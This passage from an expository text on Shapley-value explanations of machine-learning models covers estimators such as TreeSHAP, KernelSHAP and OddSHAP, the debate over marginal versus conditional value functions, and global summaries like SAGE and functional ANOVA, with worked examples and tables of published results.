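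TreeSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's paper on tree ensembles, computes exact Shapley values for decision trees without going through every set of features. It can do this because a leaf's output depends only on the questions along its path, and a set's Shapley weight depends only on its size. It goes down each tree once, tracking what proportion of the sets of each size reaches each branch. Its running time grows in proportion to TLD², where T is the number of trees, L the largest number of leaves in a tree and D the greatest depth. For one model in the paper, with 200 features and 300 trees of depth six or less, TLD² is at most about 700,000, while the number of sets is around 10⁶⁰.

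### Better estimates from the same number of evaluations

Other primary models still need sampling, and researchers have improved KernelSHAP considerably by changing which sets it samples and what it fits to them.

One improvement is to evaluate every sampled set together with its complement, the set of all the other features. In the small model, the Shapley surrogate is 3 too high for both {a} and {b, c}. These errors cancel when one output is subtracted from the other, so the difference is 2 for both the surrogate and the primary model. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco proved that KernelSHAP with paired sets gives exactly the same estimates as a regression with an extra term for every pair of features, provided there are enough samples to fit that regression. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains that pairing helps in general because Shapley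 values depend only on the differences between the outputs for sets and their complements.

Another improvement changes how often each set size is sampled. Musco and Witter's LeverageSHAP, from *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024), makes every size equally likely, while KernelSHAP samples very small and very large sets more often. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) analyses both for primary models with bounded outputs. With n features, its approximation of the error is reliable if the number of evaluations grows like n(log n)² for LeverageSHAP and n(log n)⁴ for KernelSHAP. These are upper bounds on the number needed, so they don't prove that KernelSHAP needs more evaluations, but both grow far more slowly than 2ⁿ.

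The largest gains have come from replacing the linear regression with a more flexible model of v. The estimator fits this model to the sampled sets, computes the model's Shapley values, and then discards the model. RegressionMSR, from *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025), fits an ensemble of trees, for which TreeSHAP gives exact values. It then adds a correction based on the trees' errors because, as *ShaplEIG* (2026) notes, tree-based estimates may not converge to the true values even when every set has been evaluated. PolySHAP adds interaction terms to KernelSHAP's regression and divides each term equally among its features. OddSHAP, from the paper by Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, uses trees to find the important interactions and includes only those that can affect Shapley values.

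That paper compares the estimators at about 100 evaluations per feature. The table below gives each estimator's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from sampling random orders.

| Data (number of features) | LeverageSHAP | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (14) | 12 | 5 | 7 |
| Real estate (15) | 6 | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| Photographs (16) | 29 | 8 | 11 |
| Cancer (30) | 29 | 273 | 4 |
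| Synthetic, IL60 (60) | 20 | 7 | 1 |
| Synthetic, CG60 (60) | 18 | 54 | 4 |
| Health survey, NHANES (79) | 18 | 7 | 2 |
| Crime (101) | 28 | 21 | 5 |

RegressionMSR did slightly better than OddSHAP on the film reviews and photographs, where the primary models were neural networks. The other six primary models were ensembles of trees, which probably favours estimators that use trees. OddSHAP also needs more than about ten evaluations per feature before it can model interactions.

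The newest of these estimators, *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026), chooses which sets to evaluate as it runs. It fits a Gaussian process, a model that also estimates its own uncertainty, and repeatedly picks the pair of sets expected to be most informative about the Shapley values. Averaged over 14 primary models, ShapleyOG had the lowest error at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, and it sometimes matched OddSHAP's accuracy with about half as many evaluations. However, choosing the sets took around a quarter of an hour for 8,192 evaluations of the larger models. Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG was the better choice when one evaluation took a tenth of a second or more, but that OddSHAP reached the same accuracy sooner when one took a hundredth of a second.

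### Adding terms for interactions

To show the interaction that the equal split hid, the explanation needs more terms, not more accurate estimates. A *Shapley interaction index* assigns values to pairs of features as well as to single features, and can also cover larger groups. With pairs included, the explanation of the small model is 4 for a, 2 for b and 6 for their interaction, which reproduces the model exactly.

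But the answer is no longer unique without further conditions. For example, suppose a model outputs 6 when a, b and c are all present and 0 otherwise, and the explanation can only have terms for single features and pairs. The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sarpong and Commey describe, gives 2 to each pair and 0 to each single feature. Faith-SHAP, which chooses the best fit under the Shapley kernel, gives 3 to each pair and −1 to each single feature. Both sets of values add up to 6. A reader could easily take the −1 to mean that a feature lowers the output, but no feature in this model ever does.

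The number of terms also grows quickly:

| Features | Single features | Up to pairs | Up to groups of three | All groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 10 | 55 | 175 | 1,023 |
| 20 | 20 | 210 | 1,350 | 1,048,575 |
| 101 | 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 | about 2.5 × 10³⁰ |

Nobody can read 5,151 numbers as an explanation of one prediction. They are also hard to estimate, because an ordinary regression needs at least as many evaluations as it has terms. In practice, the explanation has to leave out most interactions, and how much this loses depends on the primary model. Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues tested an estimator that assumes no interactions among five or more features. It was the most accurate method on most of the tree ensembles where they could run it, but it did badly on the neural networks for text and images, where the larger interactions remained strong.

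## What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Shapley values depend on the primary model's output when only some features are known, but a trained model can't run with inputs missing. A model that expects an applicant's income needs a number there, so every method must fill in the absent features somehow. In the small model, "absent" has so far meant 0. Other choices give different attributions for the same prediction, and the uniqueness theorem doesn't help choose among them. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) even calls the uniqueness result meaningless for this reason.

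### Three value functions

Let x be the explained input and S the set of known features. Three value functions are in common use.

A *fixed baseline* takes the absent features from one reference input x′, so v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). The *marginal* value function averages the output over values of the absent features drawn from the data independently of the known ones, so v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]. The *conditional* value function averages only over cases that match the known features, so v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

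Suppose a model uses height and weight to make a prediction about a person who is 195 cm tall. If weight is absent, a fixed baseline might replace it with 70 kg. The marginal rule uses the weights of everyone in the data, including people who weigh 45 kg. The conditional rule uses only the weights of people who are 195 cm tall.

The names vary between papers. Many authors call marginal values "interventional" and conditional values "observational", but *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a rule that follows the causal relations among the features. There are also more than three rules. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) audits eight variants, including one that draws each absent feature separately, which breaks the links among the absent features as well.

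The simplest rule is to replace an absent feature with a fixed baseline value, but that value has to be chosen. All zeros is a common choice, and *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that it can give odd results because the meaning of zero is often arbitrary. For example, zero degrees Fahrenheit is much colder than zero degrees Celsius. If the baseline is the average input, a person of average height gets an attribution of zero for height, however much the model relies on it.

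The small model, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, shows how much the baseline matters. The input being explained is again a = b = c = 1, and the model's output is 22.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | a gets | b gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| a = 1, b = 0 | 14 | 0 | 8 |
| a = 0, b = 1 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| a = 1, b = 1 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 14.5 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Each row compares the output with a different reference value. The second, for instance, explains why the output is 22 rather than the 14 the model gives when only b is 0. If a and b are independent fair coins, the four baselines are equally likely, and the last row gives the marginal values. Marginal Shapley values are always an average of this kind, over baselines drawn from the data. They explain the difference from the average output, which *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023)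 describes as easier to interpret than the difference from a single, possibly arbitrary, input.

### A feature that copies another

Now suppose that c always equals a in the data. The model still ignores c, but anyone who knows c also knows a.

| Known features | Marginal v | Conditional v |
|---|---|---|
| none | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| a | 18 | 18 |
| b | 17 | 17 |
| c | 14.5 | 18 |
| a and b | 22 | 22 |
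| a and c | 18 | 18 |
| b and c | 17 | 22 |
| a, b and c | 22 | 22 |

The two rules differ only when c is known and a is not. Under the marginal rule, a is still equally likely to be 0 or 1 after we learn that c is 1, so the expected output does not change. Under the conditional rule, we can infer from c being 1 that a is also 1.

Averaging over the six orders gives these attributions:

| Rule | a | b | c | Total |
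|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 4.25 | 3.25 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Conditional | 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 7.5 |

The conditional value of c comes from the three orders in which c precedes a. Feature c adds 3.5 in each of the two orders where it comes first and 5 in the order b, c, a. These contributions total 12, which averages to 2 over all six orders. In the other three orders, c adds nothing because a already provides all the information that c could.

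Both rows are Shapley values, and each row adds up to 22 − 14.5. Sarpong and Commey note that the two rules are certain to agree only when the features are independent, and they include stating such assumptions in their ten-item reporting checklist. Features in real data are rarely independent, so researchers have argued at length over which rule is right.

### The case for marginal values

The simplest argument against the conditional rule is that a feature the model never uses should get no credit. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) consider the model f = x₁ with a second feature, x₂, that always equals x₁. When both are 1, the conditional rule gives each an attribution of 1/4, although the model ignores x₂.

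The argument for the marginal rule is causal, and the causes it considers are the numbers entered into the program, not the person's true features. Height and weight go together in people, and a common cause may affect both, but anybody can type in a new height and leave the weight alone. Explaining the program means asking what happens when some of its inputs are set to given values and the rest vary as they normally do. Setting an input this way provides no information about the others, so they are drawn from their marginal distribution without conditioning on it.

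Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, which are hard to estimate. KernelSHAP approximates them by assuming that the features are independent, so in effect it computes marginal values. Janzing and colleagues think that this approximation, rather than the original definition, is correct, and they warn against trying to improve the software by bringing it closer to the definition.

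Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in a real task. They trained a linear model on data from 442 diabetes patients, and the fitting procedure kept only three of the ten features. The conditional rule nevertheless gave credit to the other seven. Someone using those numbers to audit the model's errors could wrongly conclude that it uses a patient's age.

Conditional values are also hard to estimate. With d features, there are 2^d sets of known features, each with its own conditional distribution. Using only exact matches in the data does not work for measurements with many decimal places. If nobody else in the data shares any of a patient's values, the first feature revealed identifies the patient and gets the whole difference from the average, and the remaining features add nothing. Each feature comes first equally often, so all of them get the same attribution, regardless of the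 model. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data was enough to cause this. Including near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how near a match must be.

### The case for conditional values

The marginal rule has a different weakness, which is that it runs the model on inputs that never occur. When a is known to be 1 and c is absent, it sets c to 0 half the time, although c always equals a. This does no harm in the small model because f ignores c. But training on such data can't distinguish the term 4a from 24a − 20c, which has the same value whenever a and c are equal. Suppose that training happened to produce

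f = 10 + 24a − 20c + 2b + 6ab.

This model gives the same output as the original on every input that occurs. Its conditional values for a, b and c are still 2, 3.5 and 2, but its marginal values are 14.25, 3.25 and −10. A reader of the marginal values would see strong effects in opposite directions for a and c, but no real case could reveal either effect.

A defender of marginal values can point out that the new model does contain those large coefficients, and that they would affect its output for an input with a = 1 and c = 0. This matters to an engineer who expects the link between a and c to break one day. For someone who only wants to understand predictions about real cases, the −10 is an arbitrary result of training.

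*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example where unrealistic inputs are almost unavoidable. If a data set includes two measurements and their product as a third feature, nearly every replacement value for the third contradicts the other two. The model has learned little about such inputs, yet its outputs for them affect the explanation. The paper also cites work by Slack and colleagues (2020) showing that this reliance on unrealistic inputs lets people deliberately manipulate the explanations.

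Covert and colleagues argue, on more theoretical grounds, that the conditional rule is the only way of removing features that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. Take a model that outputs 8 when a and c are both 1 and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 4, because a and c are both 1 half the time. An expectation formed before learning a should equal the average of the expectations formed afterwards. The conditional rule gives expectations of 8 for a = 1 and 0 for a = 0, which average 4 as required. The marginal rule gives 4 and 0, which average 2. This is a good argument if v(S) is meant to measure what the known features reveal about the output. It doesn't apply if v(S) is meant to measure what happens when someone sets those inputs, which is what Janzing and colleagues want.

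An analyst may want an explanation to give credit to features the model doesn't use. For example, a lender may leave race out of its model and still discriminate through neighbourhood, which can be a proxy for race. Marginal values would give race exactly zero credit. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. When they added body mass index to the explanation, but not to the model, the conditional rule gave it credit because it was correlated with the features in use. They suggest using this to detect hidden reliance on a sensitive feature, though they acknowledge that a simple check of correlations could do it too.

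Adding a feature to the explanation also changes the other attributions. If c is left out of the small model's explanation, the conditional values are 4.25 for a and 3.25 for b, the same as the marginal ones. Including c raises b to 3.5, although b is unrelated to c, and lowers the combined credit of a and its copy to 4. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different figures because only one included a redundant feature. They consider neither rule satisfactory.

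### Explaining the model or the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on whether someone wants to understand a particular model or the world that produced the data. They tested both rules in one setting of each kind.

In the first experiment, a model predicted whether borrowers would default on loans. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by their Shapley values, then changed up to ten of them to their average values, one at a time, to see how far the predicted risk fell. It fell much further when they ranked the features by marginal Shapley values. This was almost inevitable, because in a linear model a feature's marginal value is exactly the change that results from setting it to its average. Still, that change is what a rejected applicant would care about, and attributing her risk to a feature that the model ignores would not help her.

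In the second test, on leukaemia, Chen and colleagues took real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a Lasso, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest, so the gene it picks may not be the one that affects the response. Conditional values share the credit within the group, and ranking genes by them recovered more of the true 40.

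However, an elastic net, a form of regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features, did about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours. This suggests that researchers who want to learn about the world may do better to choose a suitable model than to correct an unsuitable one through its explanation. Chen and colleagues expect that being true to the model is the better aim for most uses of explanations.

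### Using causal knowledge

Neither rule uses information about which features cause which. *Asymmetric Shapley values*, a proposal by Frye and colleagues that Kumar and colleagues discuss, average only over orders in which causes come before their effects. If a causes c, three of the six orders remain, and the attributions are 4 for a, 3.5 for b and 0 for c. If c causes a, c gets the 4 and a gets 0, even though the formula uses a and not c. If the permitted orders count equally, a redundant effect can still change the other attributions under this method, although Kumar and colleagues say it no longer does. In this example, b gets 3.5 with c and 3.25 without it.

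*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) keeps all the orders and changes the value function instead. The new function gives the model's average output if someone intervened in the world to set the known features and let the effects spread to the others. If a causes c, or if something else causes both, changing c does nothing to a, and the attributions are 4.25, 3.25 and 0, as under the marginal rule. If c causes a, changing c also changes a, and the attributions are 2, 3.5 and 2, as under the conditional rule. The method also separates direct from indirect effects, and in this last case all of c's credit is indirect. In the small model, the causal facts therefore determine which rule applies. In practice those facts are often unknown, and it would be hard to tell from the resulting bar chart that someone had guessed them.

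### Can an irrelevant feature outrank a relevant one?

Huang and Marques-Silva raised a different objection in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), and it applies even when all the features are independent. It relies on a logical definition of relevance. A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their present values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. It is minimal if no feature can be dropped without losing that guarantee. A feature is *relevant* if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set and *irrelevant* otherwise.

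*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features, x and y, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs 1 whenever x is 1. When x is 0, it outputs 1.5 if y is 1 and −0.5 if y is 0. The input to explain is x = y = 1, where the output is 1. Holding x at 1 guarantees that output, so x is relevant and y is irrelevant.

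The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x is known, 1.25 when only y is known, and 1 when both are known. Adding x raises the output by 0.25 if x comes first and lowers it by 0.25 if x comes second, so its Shapley value is 0, even though x alone determines the prediction. Adding y raises the output by 0.5 if y comes first and doesn't change it if y comes second. The Shapley value of y is therefore 0.25, the whole difference between the prediction and the average, although y makes no difference to this prediction.

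Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features for such cases. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. This happened in only about 10% of all pairs of a function and an input, and an irrelevant feature had the highest score in under 0.2% of pairs.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) considers two replies to this critique. One is that Shapley values have other definitions. Using a fixed baseline changes the scores in the example but doesn't reliably correct them. With x = y = 0 as the baseline, x gets 0.5 and y gets 1, so y still wrongly scores higher than x. With x = 0 and y = 1, x gets −0.5 and y gets 0.

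The other reply is that tiny invented functions are weak evidence about real classifiers. But *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features, some yes-or-no functions produce misrankings, and Létoffé and colleagues construct continuous models with the same fault. These results show that size and smoothness don't rule the problem out, but not how often it affects models trained on real data.

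A stronger reply is that the two approaches measure different things. The Shapley values in the example divide up the 0.25 by which the prediction exceeds the average, and y gets credit because learning that y is 1 raises the expected output when x is unknown. The score for x is zero because two effects cancel, not because x has no effect. On this view the scores are correct, but the reply does not help a user who sees a bar for y and concludes that changing y would change the result. The critics are right that this conclusion is natural and wrong, but their claim that Shapley values for explanation are "fundamentally flawed" goes further than the examples support.

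The critics have since narrowed their claim. *The Explanation Game* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual value function rather than to Shapley values themselves. The critics now propose setting v(S) to 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and to 0 otherwise. In the example, x then gets 1 and y gets 0, as they wanted. In the small model, a and b must both be fixed to guarantee 22, so each gets one half and c gets 0. But these scores would be the same if the coefficients 4 and 2 were swapped, and they don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the output.

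Checking the guarantee over all possible inputs is also too slow for complex models, so the critics' software, nuSHAP, checks it on a sample, which can be the training data. If c equals a throughout that sample, fixing b and c guarantees 22 just as fixing a and b does. The scores become one sixth for a, two thirds for b and one sixth for c, so a feature the model does not use gets credit again.

Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 data sets and reported "essentially no correlation", but their figures are more mixed. The average similarity between the two methods' top five features was 0.0 for images of digits and 0.84 for the Iris flower data, on a scale where 0 means no overlap and values near 1 mean the same order. The two methods measure different things, so disagreement between them doesn't show which one is misleading.

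*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) argues that no single definition of an irrelevant feature is correct, and that each method should be judged by the kind of irrelevance it is meant to detect. The feature c is functionally irrelevant, because changing it alone never changes the output. It is relevant in the marginal statistical sense, because it is correlated with the output, but irrelevant in the conditional statistical sense, because it adds no information once the other features are known. The feature a is also irrelevant in the conditional sense, because its value can be worked out from c, even though the formula uses a and not c.

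Definitions of fairness differ in the same way. Demographic parity requires a model's predictions to be statistically independent of a protected attribute such as race. If a lender leaves race out of its model but keeps the applicant's neighbourhood, race is functionally irrelevant to the model, but the predictions may still be correlated with race and so violate demographic parity.

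## Do explanations of single predictions add up to an explanation of the model?

LIME and Shapley values explain one prediction at a time, but developers and auditors usually want to know what a model does across all its inputs. They commonly take the shortcut of computing attributions for many predictions and averaging them. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) interviewed ten developers with experience of interpretability tools for *Summarize with Caution*. All ten used such averages in their work, even though they knew about some of the pitfalls.

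### From many attributions to one summary

Suppose again that the features of the small model, f = 10 + 4a + 2b + 6ab, are independent fair coins. The marginal Shapley values below explain the difference between each prediction and the average output of 14.5. The Shapley value of c is always 0.

| a | b | f | Value of a | Value of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | −2.75 | −1.75 |
| 1 | 0 | 14 | 2.75 | −3.25 |
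| 0 | 1 | 12 | −4.25 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 22 | 4.25 | 3.25 |

A plain average would be zero for every feature because the positive and negative values cancel. The SHAP software therefore averages the absolute values, which gives 3.5 for a, 2.5 for b and 0 for c, and ranks the features by these averages. The ranking is reasonable here, but it doesn't show whether a raises or lowers the output, or that a and b interact.

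A *dependence plot* keeps more of the information. It has one dot per case, with the feature's value on the horizontal axis and its attribution on the vertical axis. In the plot for a, the dots are at −2.75 and −4.25 when a is 0, and at 2.75 and 4.25 when a is 1. The plot shows that a raises the output, and the vertical spread shows that the size of the effect depends on something else. A beeswarm plot puts a row of dots for each feature into one chart. But as Okeson and colleagues point out, nobody can compare hundreds of these plots, which is why developers turn to averages.

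With LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues instead showed the user a few complete explanations. Their procedure, submodular pick, first explains every prediction in a data set and gives each feature an importance equal to the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients. It then selects explanations one at a time, choosing the one that adds the most importance in features not yet shown, until it reaches the number the user has time to read. This avoids showing many nearly identical cases. However, a feature counts as shown after it has appeared once, so a second case in which it has the opposite effect adds no importance for that feature.

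### What the averages hide

Suppose a model predicts that a treatment will raise men's blood pressure by 5 and lower women's by 5, and predicts no change for untreated people. Half the people are men, and half of each sex receive the treatment. The Shapley value of the treatment is 1.25 for treated men and −1.25 for treated women, so these values average to zero. The average absolute value is 1.25, compared with 2.5 for sex. A bar chart of the average absolute values would rank the treatment second without showing that it helps one group and harms the other.

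Averages can also make a feature that strongly affects the predictions for a few people look important for everyone. Okeson and colleagues trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital gain ranked third by average absolute Shapley value, at 0.73, but it was among the three most important features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower average, 0.43, but were in the top three for 34% of people. Capital loss ranked eighth by average, but a few extreme values put it second by range, the gap between a feature's highest and lowest attributions.

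Seven of the developers then looked at four such rankings side by side. Several used the disagreements between rankings to decide what to investigate, and one traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers in the data. The developers also became less sure of what the model had learned. The researchers considered this an improvement because the single ranking had made the developers overconfident. The developers mainly complained that comparing rankings takes time.

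### Importance as a contribution to accuracy

Average attributions measure how much a feature moves the output, not whether moving it makes the predictions better. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, proposed a method called SAGE that measures the latter. It computes Shapley values for the value function

v(S) = E[ℓ(f_∅, Y)] − E[ℓ(f_S(X_S), Y)],

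where Y is the true outcome, ℓ is the loss (such as the squared error), f_S is the model's average output given the features in S, and f_∅ is its overall average output. So v(S) is the reduction in loss from knowing the features in S.

Suppose the small model's predictions are always correct and the loss is squared error. Knowing a alone reduces the expected loss by 12.25, knowing b alone reduces it by 6.25, and knowing both reduces it by 20.75. The SAGE values are therefore 13.4 for a and 7.4 for b. Now suppose the true outcome is 10 + 4a, so the model uses b even though the outcome does not depend on it. The SAGE value of b falls to −7.4, but its average absolute Shapley value is still 2.5, because that average does not depend on the outcome. Because SAGE values do depend on the outcome, they can help find faulty data. When Covert and colleagues shifted the month by one in a bank marketing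 data set, the month's SAGE value dropped sharply.

SAGE values are also the average of local Shapley values if the local values explain each case's loss instead of its prediction, so local explanations do add up in this sense. However, calculating SAGE directly needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than averaging local explanations.

To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues trained new models on several thousand subsets of the features and checked whether the total importance of a subset predicted how well its model performed. On four of the five data sets, the correlation was between 0.86 and 0.99. On images of handwritten digits it was only 0.49, and no other method did noticeably better. SAGE's correlation was never more than about 0.003 higher than that of permutation tests, which shuffle one feature at a time and measure the loss of accuracy.

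The choice between marginal and conditional value functions matters here too. Covert and colleagues define SAGE with the conditional one, although their software approximates it with marginal samples. If c always equals a, the conditional SAGE values are 6.5 for a, 7.75 for b and 6.5 for c. Feature b scores highest, but someone who could keep only one feature should keep a or c, because either alone reduces the loss by 12.25, compared with 6.25 for b. Sarpong and Commey warn against using global Shapley scores to select features because the properties that define Shapley values do not guarantee a good subset.

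### One-feature terms and interactions

*Functional ANOVA*, short for analysis of variance, gives a more precise account of what one-feature summaries leave out. It writes a model as

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …,

where f₀ is the average output, fᵢ is the effect of one feature alone, and fᵢⱼ is the interaction of two. Further terms cover larger groups. When the features are independent,

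fᵢ(xᵢ) = E[f | xᵢ] − f₀ and fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − f₀ − fᵢ(xᵢ) − fⱼ(xⱼ).

In the small model, the average output is 18 when a is 1 and 11 when a is 0, so the term for a is 3.5 or −3.5. The term for b is 2.5 or −2.5. The remainder is the interaction, which is 1.5 when a and b are equal and −1.5 when they differ. For example, when a and b are both 1, the output is 14.5 + 3.5 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 22.

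When the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the output. In the small model, the variances are 12.25 for a, 6.25 for b and 2.25 for the interaction, which total 20.75. The *additive share* is the fraction of the output variance that the best sum of one-feature functions can reproduce. Here it is 18.5/20.75, or about 89%.

Analysts often estimate the one-feature terms with *partial dependence*. They set a feature to the same value in every case in the data, leave the other features unchanged, and average the model's outputs. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove that when the features are independent, the sum of the centred partial dependence curves is the best possible additive summary. This is because the interactions are uncorrelated with every function of a single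 feature, so changing the shape of the curves can't capture any part of the interactions.

The additive share can be as low as zero. Exclusive-or outputs 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1, and 0 otherwise. If a and b are set by separate fair coin flips, the average output is 0.5 whichever value either feature takes, so the curves for a and b are both flat. Yet each feature's Shapley value is either 0.25 or −0.25 in every case. A bar chart of average absolute values would show that both features matter, but no one-feature curve could show how they affect the output.

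The additive share also depends on the distribution of the inputs. If a and b are each 1 nine times out of ten, still independently, the additive share of exclusive-or rises from 0 to 78%, because b is now nearly always 1 and switching a on therefore nearly always turns the output off. A model with a high additive share may still have strong interactions that affect only rare cases.

### When Shapley values recover the whole model

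A *generalised additive model* (GAM) is the sum of a constant and one curve per feature, with no interactions. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) works out how these models relate to Shapley values. The equal split of interactions also applies to the functional ANOVA terms, so when a and b are both 1 in the small model, a gets 3.5 + 1.5/2 = 4.25.

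If the primary model is a GAM, there are no interactions to divide among the features, so a feature's Shapley value is the height of its curve. The dots in a dependence plot lie on that curve with no vertical spread. Bordt and von Luxburg checked this on a GAM trained on survey data about travel, and the KernelSHAP estimates fell almost exactly on the model's curve. The result holds for marginal Shapley values even when the features are correlated, but for conditional values only if the features are independent.

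For any other model, averaging the local explanations loses information. In the small model, the Shapley values of a when a is 1 are 2.75 and 4.25. Their average is 3.5, which is again the one-feature term, because the interaction averages to zero. Adding the averaged curves for a and b again gives the best linear fit, 8.5 + 7a + 5b. Each local explanation adds up exactly to its prediction, but the explanation built from their averages is off by 1.5 at every input.

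Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* restore the missing part by adding interactions among up to n features. When n equals the number of features, they give the complete decomposition, but its terms are numerous and hard to estimate. In a test on checkerboard functions, which consist of a single interaction like exclusive-or, a three-way interaction could be estimated precisely. A seven-way interaction could be detected, but a precise estimate would have taken too many samples. Using too few samples also produced spurious effects among smaller groups of features.

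### Rebuilding models from their explanations

Selbæk and Hammer tested how much this loss matters for real models. They reasoned that if an explanation describes how a model uses its features, adding up the effects it assigns to them should reproduce the model's outputs. So they turned each explanation into one curve per feature, read each curve's height for a new case, and added the heights to a constant.

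Selbæk and Hammer compared partial dependence, *accumulated local effects* (ALE), SHAP and LIME. The first two already produce curves. ALE takes the cases in a narrow range of a feature, moves the feature from one end of the range to the other, averages the changes in the output, and adds up these averages from range to range. This avoids most of the unrealistic combinations that partial dependence creates. To get a curve from SHAP, they sorted the cases into 20 bins by the feature's value and averaged the attributions in each bin. For LIME, they multiplied each local coefficient by the feature's distance from its mean, then binned and averaged the results in the same way.

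Selbæk and Hammer used 13 real data sets and four kinds of primary model: random forests, gradient-boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines. They repeated the test for each combination on 20 random splits of the data, holding out a quarter of the cases each time. The scores below are the fidelity (R²) of the rebuilt predictors on the held-out cases. "Rescaled" means that they first used regression to choose a multiplier for each curve, and "shuffled" means that they put the heights along each curve in random order.

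| Method | As given | Rescaled | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | −0.416 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | −0.741 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | −0.654 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | −0.218 |

A negative score means the predictor did worse than always predicting the average output, so the last column confirms that a predictor needs a meaningful explanation to score well. SHAP ranked first and LIME last, while the difference between ALE and partial dependence was too small to be reliable.

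LIME gained most from rescaling, because its ridge penalty shrinks the coefficients and makes its curves too flat. Its explanations contained more information than the first score suggests, but a user who reads the numbers as given would underestimate the effects. Rescaling also cut SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so most of that lead came from better estimates of the size of the effects, not their shape. Selbæk and Hammer also tried keeping LIME's explanations local by predicting each new case with an average of the linear models fitted nearby, but this scored only 0.463.

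Selbæk and Hammer created nine synthetic designs, five of them with independent features. On all five, SHAP scored slightly lower than partial dependence, by 0.005 on average. The theory predicts this, because when features are independent the averaged SHAP curve is just a noisier estimate of the partial dependence curve. On the real data sets, where features are correlated, SHAP did better on 12 of 13.

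Only SHAP and LIME needed sorting into bins, and this may have given SHAP its advantage. To test this, Selbæk and Hammer applied the same binning to the primary model's own outputs, without using any explanation method. After rescaling, this scored 0.781, below SHAP, ALE and partial dependence. Binning alone therefore can't account for SHAP's score, but it could still have contributed to its lead of only 0.018.

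Correlation also undermines partial dependence as a measure of the additive share. In 48% of the comparisons on real data, another method reproduced more of the model than the sum of partial dependence curves did. Selbæk and Hammer estimate from a synthetic design that using the curves without rescaling loses 1–2% of R² for typical correlations. The loss appears much larger on their real data, where rescaling raised the score of partial dependence by about 15%. They also left out one data set, from a telescope, because partial dependence failed so badly on it for one model that the result dominated the averages.

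For the classification tasks, they also used AUC to measure how well each rebuilt predictor recovered the true outcomes. AUC is the probability that a predictor gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Primary models | 0.917 |
| Additive model fitted to the outcomes | 0.900 |
| Rebuilt from SHAP | 0.895 |
| Rebuilt from partial dependence | 0.890 |
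| Linear model fitted to the outcomes | 0.883 |
| Rebuilt from ALE | 0.870 |
| Rebuilt from LIME | 0.845 |

Selbæk and Hammer take these results as mild support for using an accurate black box with explanations, because this keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations convey almost as much as an additive model would. But the SHAP curves leave out the interactions that make the primary model more accurate. Anyone who will only ever look at one-feature curves loses 0.017 of AUC by using the additive model, though the curves then describe the model exactly because they are the model itself.

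### Do quality metrics notice a damaged explanation?

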